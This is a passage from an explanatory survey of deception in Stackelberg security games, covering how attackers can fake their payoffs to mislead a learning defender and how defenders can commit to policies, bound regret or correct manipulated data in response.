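This is just enough coverage to bring the defender's payoff at *i* up to the maximin value, or no coverage if the payoff is already that high without it. The maximin strategy gives every target this minimum, so the attacker only has to pick the target it likes best. Its true payoffs affect which target it attacks but not how the defender spreads the guards.

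Nguyen and Xu illustrate the result with one guard and three targets:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff if the attack fails / succeeds | 1 / −3 | 3 / −2 | 1 / 0 |
| Attacker's true payoff if the attack succeeds / fails | 2 / −3 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 |
| Coverage against an honest attacker | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Coverage after the best lie | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

An honest attacker goes to target 3, and each side's expected payoff is 1/3. A deceptive attacker acts as though its payoffs at targets 1 and 2 were the opposite of the defender's, and as though target 3 were only just worth attacking. The defender then never guards target 3, and the attacker gets 1 there while the defender gets 0. The attacker would gain even more from an unguarded target 1, but it cannot bring that about by lying. A defender that expected an attack on target 1 would always move some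 coverage there, because it would lose 3 if it left the target open.

The defender gets 0, which is better than its maximin value of −1/3, because the attacker chose a target where a successful attack does no harm. A defender that plays maximin can therefore get more than its worst-case payoff. An attacker whose true payoffs are the opposite of the defender's gains nothing by lying, because the defender would play maximin against it even if it were honest.

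### How much the liar needs

Under the theorem, the attacker has great freedom to lie, but it often needs only one false identity. Gan and colleagues proved that if the defender's maximin strategy gives every target some coverage and none full coverage, it is optimal for the attacker to act as if the game were zero-sum. This pretence is easy to believe because defenders tend to expect opponents who want to do as much harm as possible.

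An attacker can also mislead the defender by acting as though its circumstances had not changed. In Gan, Xu and colleagues' *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), one patrol protects two conservation areas, and the poacher's payoffs depend on black-market prices. In some periods a successful hunt is worth 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, and in others it is worth 1 in either area. The poacher always loses 1 if caught. When area 1 is worth more, the defender's best strategy against an honest poacher is to cover it three quarters of the time, which gives the poacher an expected payoff of 0. If the poacher keeps acting as though prices were equal, the defender splits its time evenly and the poacher earns 1 per hunt in area 1 on average. The defender's expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 0.

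Gan and colleagues simulated games with 100 possible attacker types, in which each attacker could imitate any type on the list. A defender who ignored the possibility of deception lost very little when all the types were random, but much more when the list also included the zero-sum type.

Nguyen and Xu found that the attacker clearly gained, and the defender lost substantially, even when the attacker could not choose its pretended payoffs freely. In their simulations, payoffs ran up to 10 points, and the attacker could vary each pretended payoff only within an interval one or two points wide. The attacker gained more when the intervals were wider and when it could lie about more targets, although each additional target helped less than the one before. These results probably differ from Gan and colleagues' because Nguyen and Xu's attacker could adjust each payoff, while Gan and colleagues'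 attacker had to pick a type from the list.

Both studies also assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence after the defender has chosen a defence. Under the best lie, the attacker loses nothing by doing so, because it attacks the target it truly prefers given the maximin coverages. An attacker who drops the pretence can briefly do better with a different lie. If it acts as though A were worth 0.5, the defender covers A only a third of the time and expects an attack on B. Attacking A is then worth 2 to the attacker, but it exposes the lie. Gan and colleagues leave such switches out of their model because the defender would notice and the contest would become more complicated.

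The theorem leaves out what the attacker gives up while the defender is learning. This omission matters little in the two-target game. If the defender tests a coverage of 0.6 at A, the liar has to attack B, which is worth 0.6, even though A is worth 1.2. Its first attack after the defender settles on half coverage gains 0.75 over the honest result, which more than makes up for the loss. The liar loses more if the defender runs many such tests, and an attacker who will soon move elsewhere may never make up the loss.

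Lack of information may be a bigger obstacle. To pretend that its preferences are the exact opposite of the defender's, the attacker must know how much the defender values each target. A poacher can guess that rangers care more about rhinos than antelope, but probably not how much more. The attacker must also expect the defender to trust what it learns and respond with the equilibrium defence.

### Lies in other Stackelberg games

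The maximin result depends on the structure of security games. Nguyen and Xu show this with the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. If both go to the opera, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If both go to basketball, the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 2. If they go to different places, both get nothing. If the follower is honest, the leader commits to the opera. But the follower can pretend to prefer basketball whatever the leader does. This lie works as a commitment, so the leader goes to basketball and the follower gets 2. If the follower instead induced the leader to play maximin, the follower would get only 4/3.

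*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can use false payoffs to bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least the leader's maximin value, and no others. The follower behaves as if it would answer any other commitment with a reply that is bad for the leader. The difficult part of the proof is finding a consistent set of payoffs that would explain these replies. Birmpas and colleagues proved that such payoffs always exist and that a computer can find the best false payoffs for the follower in polynomial time.

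In the two-target game, their condition gives the same limit as before. An attack on A must leave the defender with at least −1/2, so A's coverage can't go below 1/2. In other games, such as the battle of the sexes, the follower may prefer an outcome that gives the leader much more than its maximin value.

In some games, a lie can help both sides. Gan, Xu and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. An honest follower always defects, so the leader defects as well. If the follower convincingly pretends to enjoy mutual cooperation, the leader commits to cooperating. The follower then has to cooperate to keep up the pretence, and both lose 1 instead of 2. This can't happen in the security games described here, because the attacker gains from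 lying only if the defender covers its target less, which is bad for the defender.

### One deceiver among honest attackers

Rangers usually can't tell one poacher's snares from another's, so they fit one model to all the attacks. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2021) studies what happens if one attacker is perfectly rational and deceptive. The defender in the paper's model knows the attackers' payoffs but not how rational they are, so it fits a single quantal response (QR) parameter λ to the whole population. The deceiver controls a fixed share of the attacks and can't influence the rest.

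The deceiver's problem has two others inside it. For every set of attacks it considers, it must work out which λ the defender would fit. It must then work out which coverages the defender would choose for that λ, and finally how much its own best target would be worth against those coverages. There are far too many possible sets of attacks to try them all, so Nguyen, Sinha and He start from one set and improve it step by step. If $z$ is the number of attacks on some target during the learning period, the effect of a small change in $z$ on the deceiver's later payoff is

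$$\frac{\partial U^a}{\partial z} = \sum_j \frac{\partial U^a}{\partial c_j}\cdot\frac{\partial c_j}{\partial \lambda}\cdot\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial z}$$

Read from right to left, the terms describe how the extra attacks change the fitted λ, how the new λ changes the coverages, and how the new coverages change the deceiver's payoff. The middle term is the hardest to calculate because there is no formula for the best coverages. But each λ provably has exactly one best defence, which makes it possible to calculate how the defence shifts as λ changes. The method can stop at a lie that small changes don't improve, so a better one may exist.

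In the two-target game, a deceiver can easily change the fitted λ. The earlier record of 73 attacks on A and 27 on B at half coverage gave a λ of about 1. If a rational attacker adds 50 more attacks and always chooses its best target, all 50 fall on A and the fitted λ rises to about 1.5. If it sends 45 of them to B instead, the totals are 78 and 72, and the fitted λ drops to 0.08, which leads the defender to believe that attackers choose almost at random.

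In this game, however, the lie gains the deceiver very little. The best coverage of A is about 0.63 for λ = 1.5 and 0.625 for λ = 0.08, so the deceiver gains less than 0.02 points per attack after giving up 45 points to mislead the defender. Because the defender already knows the payoffs, the deceiver can only move the defender among the defences that are best for some value of λ. Even if the defender would otherwise have planned for perfect rationality, a false λ could reduce the coverage of A only from 0.75 to 0.625, whereas a lie about payoffs can reduce it to 0.5.

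With more targets, those defences can differ much more. In Pita, Yang and colleagues' experiment, for example, a badly fitted λ left a valuable gate poorly guarded. Nobody had tried to deceive the defender, but an attacker who wanted to do so would want it to learn a low λ.

Nguyen, Sinha and He measured the effect in simulated games with 40 targets. For each game, they drew five defences at random and simulated 50 honest attacks against each, using QR with a fixed λ. They then added the rational attacker's attacks, which made up 10 to 90 per cent of the total, and compared a deceptive attacker with one that simply chose its best target. Each point on their graphs averages more than 3,000 games.

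The deceiver did significantly better on average than a rational attacker who behaved honestly, and the defender did significantly worse. The fitted λ rose with the honest attackers' rationality when nobody lied, but deception made it very low. The deceiver's payoff increased quickly with its share of the attacks. The deceiver also did better when the honest attackers chose nearly at random, because their attacks then had less influence on what the defender learned.

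These results show what a well-informed deceiver could do against an unsuspecting defender. The deceiver knows where all the honest attacks fell and how the defender will use them. It also counts only its payoff after the learning period, ignoring what it loses by attacking poor targets during that period. In the two-target example, it would have needed thousands of later attacks to make up that loss.

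### When lying has a price

*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) accounts for what an attacker loses by lying. Its games last two or three rounds, and each side tries to maximise its total payoff. The attacker knows its own type, while the defender knows only how likely each type is and updates this belief after every attack. Unlike in a Stackelberg game, both sides move at the same time, so the attacker doesn't see the current coverages before choosing.

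The defender in these games expects the attacker to lie, which limits what lying can achieve. Suppose there are two equally likely types of attacker, one that prefers target A and one that prefers target B. If each type attacks the target it prefers, an attack on B proves that the attacker is the second type. If the first type attacks B half the time to mislead the defender, and the second type always attacks B, an attack on B leaves a one-in-three chance that the attacker is the first type. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues looked for equilibria in which neither side can gain by changing its plan and the defender's beliefs account for the attacker's lying in this way.

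An attack counted as a lie if another target would have given the attacker a higher payoff in that round. In games with two attacker types, lying was most common when the defender was unsure which type it faced, since an attacker can do little to change a belief that is already close to certain. Attackers lied more when there were more targets and less when there were more guards. They have no reason to lie in the last round, and they lied slightly more in the first round of three-round games than in the first round of two-round games because they had longer to benefit.

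Nguyen, Wang and colleagues compared defenders in three-round games with five targets. A defender who treated every attack as honest lost heavily to a deceptive attacker, while one who allowed for deception avoided most of the loss. So even two or three rounds can be enough for an attacker to gain by deceiving a trusting defender, at least when payoffs are drawn at random. Their method was too slow for longer games, taking more than 24 minutes to solve one of this size.

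They also proved a result for the Stackelberg setting, where the attacker sees the coverages before each attack. With two targets, two attacker types and one guard, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker never lies. The proof assumes that the defender doesn't choose at random which coverages to announce, and that every success brings a positive payoff and every failure a negative one. The result doesn't contradict the maximin theorem, because the defender in that theorem believes whatever the attacks seem to show. It also doesn't rule out other equilibria in which the attacker lies.

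### An attacker who knows what the defender has learned

An even better-informed attacker could follow the defender's learning as it happens. In December 2025, Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, in *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, simulated such an attacker on a network of three linked computer systems. Each system is either compromised or not, and in each step both sides choose one system to attack or defend. The defender uses *Q-learning*, a standard method for learning from rewards. It keeps an estimate $q(s,d)$ of how good each action *d* is in each state *s* of the network, and after every step it updates the estimate for what it just did:

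$$q(s,d) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,q(s,d) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{d'} q(s',d')\right)$$

Here *r* is the reward the defender received, *s′* is the new state and γ is the weight on future rewards. The simulations set α to 0.05, so each experience moves the estimate a twentieth of the way towards the new evidence. The defender then chooses its next action at random, with probabilities given by the QR formula using these estimates in place of expected utilities.

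The attacker knows the game and the defender's learning rule, and it sees what both sides do. It can therefore calculate the defender's current estimates, predict how likely each defence is, and plan attacks that will change the estimates in its favour. It earned significantly more than an ordinary attacker that also used Q-learning against the same defender.

The attacker that planned ahead also beat a greedy attacker who knew the defender's estimates but only maximised the immediate reward. Both could predict the defender equally well, so the difference comes from planning ahead. The experiment doesn't show how much of that advantage comes from manipulating what the defender learns and how much comes from planning the attack on the network itself, such as which system to compromise first.

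When Arslantas and colleagues made the defender choose more randomly, the expert attacker's total reward rose, but its advantage over the ordinary attacker shrank. A more random defender protects the network less well but is also harder for an expert to predict. In these simulations, the attacker trained for 50 rounds, with five million samples in each. A real intruder would need a very accurate copy of the defender's system to do the same.

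### Do people deceive in this way?

All of these deceptive attackers are computer models, which show what an attacker could gain from deception but not that real attackers attempt it. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues write in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game* that a clever real-world attacker can fool a defender's learning algorithm, which is a reasonable warning but not something they observed. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people in a security game deceive a defender who learns from their attacks, and there seems to be no documented case of a poacher or smuggler doing so.

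The lack of known cases is weak evidence that deception is rare, because a good imitation cannot be detected from attack records alone. Researchers would need separate evidence of what the attacker wants, such as market prices or interviews with convicted poachers.

The five-round poaching experiment by Kar, Fang and colleagues is a poor test of whether people mislead a learning defender. Each player made only one of about 40 attacks in a round, so even a player who understood the learning process could hardly have influenced it. A better test would match one player against one learning defender for many rounds and check whether the player attacks worse targets early and gains from it later.

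The closest evidence comes from an economics experiment, *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2005), in which people played against computer programs that used standard learning rules. The game was a *Cournot duopoly*, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If both firms produce 4 units, each earns 16. A player who raises output to 6 earns 12 in the first round. But a program that always responds optimally to the previous round then cuts its output to 3, and the player earns 18 in each later round by staying at 6.

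Economists call this *strategic teaching*. *Rage Against the Machines* reports that the people in the experiment did it frequently, and that every learning rule except imitation could be exploited. The participants didn't know which rule their opponent followed, so people can evidently learn to steer a program without the complete knowledge that the computed deceivers have.

The duopoly is still very different from a security game. A deceptive attacker has to pass up good targets and hope that the defender draws the wrong conclusion, whereas the duopoly player has nothing to hide, because producing 6 units remains the profitable choice after the program has adjusted. The duopoly player also sees the program's response in the next round, while a poacher may wait months for the patrols to change and may never find out why they changed.

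The player is also the only one who benefits from teaching the program. A poacher who misleads the rangers bears all the losses from attacking poor targets, while every other poacher in the park benefits from the weaker defence. In the earlier example with 73 attacks on A and 27 on B, moving a single attack from A to B lowers the fitted λ only from 0.99 to 0.94. One of a hundred independent poachers therefore has little influence and little reason to use it. A syndicate that sets most of the snares in a park has much more influence and much more reason to use it, provided that it plans to hunt there long enough to make up its losses.

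## How can a defender learn when attack data may be false?

An attacker who lies about its payoffs gains only because it can predict how the defender will respond to the false data. In the two-target game, the attacker acts as though A were worth 1 instead of 3, and the defender responds by splitting the guard evenly. The defender may never find out that the data is false, but it can change how it responds to the data.

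### Committing to a policy

Suppose the defender covers A with probability 1/2 and B with probability 49/100 whenever the attacks suggest that the targets are equally valuable. An attacker who really valued them equally would slightly prefer B, so the liar must also attack B to keep up the pretence. Attacking B earns it only about 1/2, while it would have earned 3/4 by being honest.

Gan and colleagues, who give this example, propose that the defender commit in advance to a *policy*, a rule that assigns a defence to each attacker type the defender might learn. The attacker knows the policy, either from experience or because the defender announces it, and chooses which type to imitate. Choosing the policy is therefore the first move in a larger Stackelberg game.

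The adjustment has to differ between types. If the defender always took 0.01 off B's coverage, an honest attacker would face coverage of 0.75 on A and 0.24 on B and would attack B, and the defender would lose 0.76 instead of 0.25. Adjusting only when the targets look exactly equal doesn't work either, because the attacker can pretend that A is worth 1.01 and earn 1.49.

To compare policies, Gan and colleagues needed a measure of quality. The result against the worst attacker type is no use, because no policy can get more than the maximin value from an attacker whose payoffs are the exact opposite of the defender's. They therefore compare the defender's result against each type with what it would have got if that type had been honest. The *efficiency* of a policy π is the lowest of these ratios:

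$$\text{EoP}(\pi) = \min_\theta \frac{u^d(\pi(\beta_\theta))}{\hat u(\theta)}$$

Here $\beta_\theta$ is the type that an attacker of true type θ does best to imitate, and $\hat u(\theta)$ is the defender's equilibrium payoff against an honest attacker of type θ. A constant is first added to the defender's payoffs so that none is negative.

In the two-target game, adding 1 to the defender's payoffs makes a stopped attack worth 1 and a successful one worth 0. The attacker is one of two types, one that values A at 3 and one that values A at 1. A defender who believes everything gets 1/2 from the first type instead of 3/4, so its efficiency is 2/3. If the defender instead protects A with probability 0.74 and the other target with probability 0.26 when A seems to be worth 3, and uses probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 when the targets seem equal, both types do best by being honest and the efficiency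 rises to 0.98. These figures depend on the constant added to the payoffs. Adding 10 instead of 1 would raise the trusting policy's efficiency to 0.97 without changing the game.

For a finite list of types, Gan and colleagues' algorithm tests whether any policy reaches a given efficiency ξ, then tries higher or lower values until it gets close to the best one. It sorts the types by how much the defender would get from each if it were honest, starting with the highest. For each type, it gives every target the lowest coverage that meets two conditions:

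- An attack there leaves the defender with at least a share ξ of its honest result.
- No type earlier in the list would gain by imitating this one and attacking there.

The algorithm never raises a target's coverage above its equilibrium level for that type. It does not need to prevent attackers from imitating a type earlier in the list, because the defender still gets a share ξ of an even better result when they do. If a policy with efficiency ξ exists, the algorithm finds one under which every type does best by being honest. It runs in polynomial time for security games, although the same problem is NP-hard for Stackelberg games in general.

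When the list of types is infinite or unknown, they suggest a *QR policy*, in which the defender applies the quantal response (QR) formula to its own choices. The defender plays the equilibrium coverages for the type it has learned, but randomly chooses which of the tied targets to make slightly more attractive, with a higher probability for targets where an attack would hurt it less. This makes no difference to an honest attacker, who values the tied targets equally, but it matters to a liar, who wants one of them in particular.

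In the two-target game, this reduces the gain from lying but does not remove it. An attacker who pretends that the targets are equal gets each one half the time, for an average payoff of 1. It can do slightly better by pretending that A is worth about 1.3. If the parameter in the defender's formula is 10, this lie earns the attacker 1.15, compared with 1.5 against a trusting defender, and the defender's payoff improves from −0.50 to −0.46.

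In Gan and colleagues' simulations, trusting the data hurt the defender much only when the list of types included the zero-sum one. In that case, the best policy was far more efficient than trusting the data, sometimes with an efficiency close to 1, and the QR policy usually fell between the two. Without the zero-sum type, even the best policy gained very little.

All these policies depend on the lying attacker continuing to pretend. At coverages of 0.50 and 0.49, attacking A still has an expected payoff of 1.5 for an attacker who values it at 3, so one who plans only one more attack can stop pretending and take that payoff.

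### Working back from manipulated data

When one deceiver hides among many honest attackers, the defender can try to work out how the honest ones behave. In the setting described earlier, a rational deceiver distorts the single QR parameter λ that the defender fits to all the attacks. Butler, Nguyen and Sinha's *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* looks for the honest attackers' true λ in this setting.

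In the earlier example, the combined record at half coverage was 78 attacks on A and 72 on B, which gave a fitted λ of 0.08. If the defender knows that 50 of the 150 attacks came from a deceiver, the honest attackers could have made from 28 to 78 of the attacks on A. Their true λ could then lie anywhere between 0 and about 1.27, which includes the correct value of 1.

Butler and colleagues narrow the range by assuming the deceiver chose the lie that suited it best. They proved that the λ the defender learns after the best lie never falls as the true λ rises. The values of the true λ that could have produced the observed estimate therefore form an interval. They find each end by trying a value for the true λ, computing the deceiver's best lie for it, and raising or lowering the value according to the result.

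With few attacks, luck can also move the estimate. To separate luck from the effect of λ, they simulate the honest attacks with the same set of random numbers for every guess of λ. They repeat the search with ten different sets of random numbers and keep an interval wide enough to include all the answers.

The defender then plans for the worst λ in the interval. If there are *f* deceptive attacks for every honest one, and *j* is the rational attacker's best target, it solves

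$$\max_c\ \left[ f\,u^d(c,j) + \min_{\lambda \in [\lambda_{min},\,\lambda_{max}]} \sum_i q_i(c;\lambda)\,u^d(c,i) \right]$$

once for each possible *j* and keeps the best answer.

In the two-target game with the wide range from 0 to 1.27, the worst case is λ = 0, where the honest attackers choose at random and the defender gets −1/2 from them at any coverage. The defender can improve its result only against the rational attacker, so it raises coverage of A from 0.625 to just below 3/4. At a coverage of 0.74, the deceiver's payoff falls from about 1.13 to 0.78, and the defender's average over all attackers improves from −0.44 to −0.42. A defender who knew that the true λ was 1 would choose almost the same coverage, so the gain in this game comes from planning for the rational attacker and not from estimating λ.

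Butler and colleagues simulated games with 20 or 30 targets and 50 honest attacks against each of five defences. As the deceiver's share of the attacks grew, the defender's payoff fell steeply if it ignored deception, but only gradually if it used their method. Against that method, the deceiver also did worse as its share grew, because the defender knew the share and planned more for a rational attacker. The simulations did not include a defender who planned for the rational attacker but used the distorted λ, so they don't show how much the interval helped. They also don't show what happens when the defender misjudges the deceiver's share, and that share would be hard to learn from snares.

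Butler and colleagues also limit how far each side thinks ahead by using a *cognitive hierarchy*, a model in which each player expects the others to reason no further than a fixed number of steps. At level 1, the rational attacker is honest and the defender trusts the data. A level 2 attacker deceives a defender it believes to be at level 1. Their defender goes no higher than level 2, where it tries to undo that deception.

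A level 3 attacker would expect this correction and choose a different lie. The true λ could then lie outside the defender's interval, and the defence would no longer protect against the worst case. Butler and colleagues did not test such an attacker. They point to experiments in which most people reason only a few levels deep. But their deceiver already solves a difficult optimisation problem perfectly, so it seems odd to assume that it would not anticipate the correction. The wider range in the two-target example would still hold against a level 3 attacker, because it allows for every way the deceiver could have divided its attacks, but it gives the defender less information.

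### Learning with a regret guarantee

Both of these methods need a fairly detailed model of the lying attacker. *Online learning* needs less information. The defender updates its strategy after every round, and a theorem limits how badly it can do, whatever sequence of attackers appears. The usual measure is *regret*, the difference between the defender's payoff and the payoff it would have got from the best single strategy in hindsight.

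In *Commitment Without Regrets* (2015), Balcan, Blum and colleagues applied this idea to security games. Each attacker belongs to one of *k* known types and chooses a best response to the current coverages. If $\theta_t$ is the type in round *t* and $b_\theta(c)$ is the target that type θ attacks when the coverages are *c*, the regret after *T* rounds is

$$\max_c \sum_{t=1}^T u^d(c, b_{\theta_t}(c)) - \sum_{t=1}^T u^d(c_t, b_{\theta_t}(c_t))$$

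The first sum accounts for how attackers would respond to the alternative defence. Suppose a defender splits the guard evenly between A and B for 100 rounds against an honest attacker who values A at 3. The attacker always chooses A, and the defender loses 50. Always guarding A would have stopped those attacks, but the attacker would have gone to B instead. The best fixed defence would have lost about 25, so the defender's regret is about 25.

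An algorithm has *no regret* if its average regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Standard algorithms achieve this by giving more weight to strategies that would have done well so far, but they need a manageable list of strategies, and there are infinitely many possible coverages. Balcan and colleagues divide the coverages into regions within which each attacker type always chooses the same target. The defender's payoff changes linearly within a region, so the best coverages are at a corner or very close to one, and the algorithm only has to compare corners.

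If the defender can see each attacker's type after the attack, the regret with *n* targets is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{T\,n^2 k \log(nk)}$$

If the defender sees only which target the attacker chose, the bound becomes $T^{2/3}\,nk\log^{1/3}(nk)$. The defender then has to use some rounds to test how common the different types are. Halving the bound on average regret takes four times as many rounds in the first case and eight times as many in the second.

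These bounds are of little practical use to a park. Suppose there are ten targets and three attacker types, payoffs run from −1 to 1, and the unstated constants in the bounds are 1. The bounds would then guarantee an average regret of 0.1 only after about 100,000 attacks if the defender sees each attacker's type, and about 90 million if it sees only which target was attacked. The algorithms may learn much faster in practice, but Balcan and colleagues did not run them. Some steps of the algorithms also take exponential time.

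The defender needs the list of attacker types. Balcan and colleagues proved that if attackers can have any payoffs, every algorithm can suffer an average regret of at least 1/2. In their example, the defender chooses the probability of guarding one target rather than another. If that probability falls within a certain interval, the attacker goes to a harmless third target. Otherwise, the defender loses 1. After each attack, the interval shrinks to its left or right half at random, so the defender guesses wrong half the time. But some probability lies in all the intervals, and a defender who had used it every time would have lost nothing.

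In *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge*, Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings give a guarantee for a defender who knows neither the payoffs nor how attackers behave. Balcan and colleagues showed that low regret is impossible against unrestricted attacker types, so this guarantee must compare the defender with a less demanding standard.

In *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, Chen, Ji and Han (2026) model the attackers and use online learning to adjust to whichever ones appear. They combine *follow the perturbed leader* with an existing solver for games that have several attacker types. This method adds random noise to the record of past attackers, then finds the best defence against the altered record. Without the noise, an attacker could use the record to predict every change in the defence, as in the earlier example of alternating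 between ten attacks on A and ten on B. A similar combination with QR would suit human attackers better. Balcan and colleagues assumed that attackers never make mistakes, and they left open whether an algorithm could have no regret against attackers with limited rationality and limited surveillance.

Low regret does not protect a defender from an attacker who lies consistently, because regret is measured against what the defender could have achieved against the attackers it appeared to face. If the attacker always acts as though A and B were equally valuable, the best fixed defence against that behaviour is to split the guard evenly. A defender who does so has no regret but gets −1/2, the same result as a defender who was completely fooled.

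### Attackers who plan ahead

Lying lowers the attacker's payoff now and raises it later, so the defender can discourage it by learning slowly. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who know the defender's learning algorithm and plan ahead, but value a payoff one round later at only a fraction γ of the same payoff now, perhaps because they may not be around to collect it.

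If the defender waits *D* rounds before using what it learned from an attack, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the most an attacker can gain from a lie is

$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

It will therefore never give up more than this amount to lie. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 70 rounds brings the limit below 0.01.

In the earlier two-target example, where the defender tests a coverage of 0.6 on A, the attacker loses 0.6 at first by lying and then gains 0.75 per attack. With γ = 0.9, those gains are worth 7.5 in total if they start immediately, but less than 0.6 if they start after 24 rounds, so the attacker would then lose more by lying than it gains. The attacker can still lie with almost no loss if the defender tests a coverage of 0.74, because attacking B then lowers its payoff by only 0.04.

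The defender therefore needs a learning method that tolerates false answers near the point where the attacker switches targets. Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm, CLINCH, looks for the defence that makes the attacker's best target worth as little as possible without wasting coverage, which is also the best defence for the defender. If the attacker attacks a target during a test, the best defence must cover that target at least as much as the test did, minus a small allowance for lies. If it covered the target less, that target would be worth more to the attacker than any target was in the test.

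In the two-target game, an attack on A when its coverage is 1/2 shows that A needs at least 1/2. An attack on B when A has 0.8 and B has 0.2 shows that B needs at least 0.2, so A can have at most 0.8. Further tests narrow A's range toward 3/4. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, while the best earlier method needed a number that grew with the cube of the number of targets. While waiting between tests, the defender plays its best estimate so far. When the defender doesn't know γ, it can run several copies of the search with different delays and combine their answers.

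With a known γ, the total regret over *T* rounds is at most of the order of

$$n\left(\log T + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. This is much better than a bound that grows with √*T*, and here the benchmark is the defender's equilibrium payoff against the attacker's *true* payoffs. A defender can thus avoid being pushed down to its maximin value, even by an attacker who knows how it learns. The maximin theorem doesn't rule this out, because it ignores the cost of lying during learning.

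This protection works only if the attacker is less patient than the defender. With γ = 0.99, Haghtalab and colleagues' formula gives a delay of 922 rounds to keep sacrifices below 0.01. At the Ugandan rate of 655 recorded attacks a year, each test would take about 17 months. A syndicate that expects to hunt in the same park for years could well be that patient.

Ordinary human error would also be a problem for CLINCH. It allows for small mistakes, but at half coverage a QR attacker with λ = 1 chooses B 27 per cent of the time, even though A is worth a full point more. A single such attack would make the algorithm rule out any coverage of B below half, so it would never return to the correct answer of 1/4. The defender could repeat each test and use the target attacked most often, but this would take longer. Methods that learn from QR attackers have the opposite weakness, because they allow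 for random mistakes but not for attacks chosen to mislead the defender.

### Profiting from a no-regret learner

An opponent can sometimes exploit a no-regret learner without causing it any regret. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies games where both players move at once and the learner measures regret by taking the opponent's past moves as given. In one example, the opponent chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell of the table gives the opponent's payoff first, and 0.01 stands for a small positive number.

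| Opponent's move | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

An opponent that commits to a single mixed strategy can get at most 0. But suppose it plays Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest. A learner who always chooses the move with the highest total so far will start with Left, which earns 5 points by halfway. About five rounds of Bottom wipe out those points. Mid is now the best response, but its total is about −500 from the first half, so the learner switches to Right. The opponent then gains 2 in almost every remaining round, for a total of about 990.

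The learner ends with about 0 points, which is also the most that any fixed move would have earned, so it has no regret. But if it had played Mid in every round where it played Right, it would have gained about 495 points. *Swap regret* measures, for each move, how much the learner would have gained by replacing it with another move every time. Known methods can turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

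Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent facing a no-regret learner can always get close to its Stackelberg value, which is what it would get by committing first. It can't get more than this on average if the learner has no swap regret, if the learner has only two moves, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. The trick in the example works against *mean-based* learners, which favour the moves with the best past record. Several of the most common algorithms are mean-based.

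A defender who only reacts to past attacks thus gives the attacker the advantage of moving first. In the two-target game, if the attacker sends slightly less than half its attacks to A, the defender learns to guard B. The attacker gets nearly 3/2 per round and the defender about −1/2, the same payoffs as under the attacker's best lie. Having no swap regret would not help the defender here, because the attacker already gets no more than its Stackelberg value. No swap regret matters in larger games, where the defender has more than two choices and the attacker might otherwise get more than that value.

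Uncertainty in the learner's data does not remove the opponent's advantage. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (October 2026), studied zero-sum games in which random errors affect the learner's record of how well each move has done. Under certain conditions, an opponent who knows the learning rule can still gain a total of order √*T* above the value of the game over *T* rounds, even without seeing the errors. One method is to predict the learner's average response and lean slightly towards the strategy that exploits it. Another is to alternate strategies and profit from the learner's adjustments. An opponent who plays one fixed strategy gains at most a constant amount under the conditions they studied.

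If the opponent's total gain is of order √*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, its average gain per round shrinks toward zero as *T* grows. With a constant of 1, the opponent gains 100 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. But in games that are not zero-sum, such as most security games, the total gain can grow in proportion to *T*, as in Deng and colleagues' example.

Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the opponent's best plan. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) study how hard this is. Even if it is hard, that would give the defender only limited protection, because an attacker doesn't need the best plan; in the example, switching once at halfway was enough.

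### When both sides are learning

Some uncertainty about an opponent remains however well the defender learns. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games, perfectly rational players who don't know each other's payoffs can't both learn to predict each other.

The game of matching pennies illustrates the argument. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they don't. The prizes are snacks, such as an ice cream or a milkshake, so neither player knows how much the other values each outcome. Suppose the first player predicts that the second will show tails, and so decides to show tails too. If the second player is good at predicting, she foresees this and shows heads, which makes the first player's prediction wrong.

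Both players can predict well only if at least one of them intends to choose at random. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when she is exactly indifferent between her two choices. If she expects her opponent to show heads with probability 0.127, for example, her preferences must make her indifferent at exactly that probability. At any point in the game, only finitely many histories are possible, so she could have made only finitely many predictions. If her preferences are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that they make her indifferent at one of those predictions is zero.

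This simple version assumes the players care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended the result to players who plan ahead, whatever learning rule they use. They start from a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their moves, and add small random amounts to the payoffs. With probability one, at least one player's prediction errors never fade away. According to the published abstract, the errors occur "a positive fraction of the time", which need not be every time.

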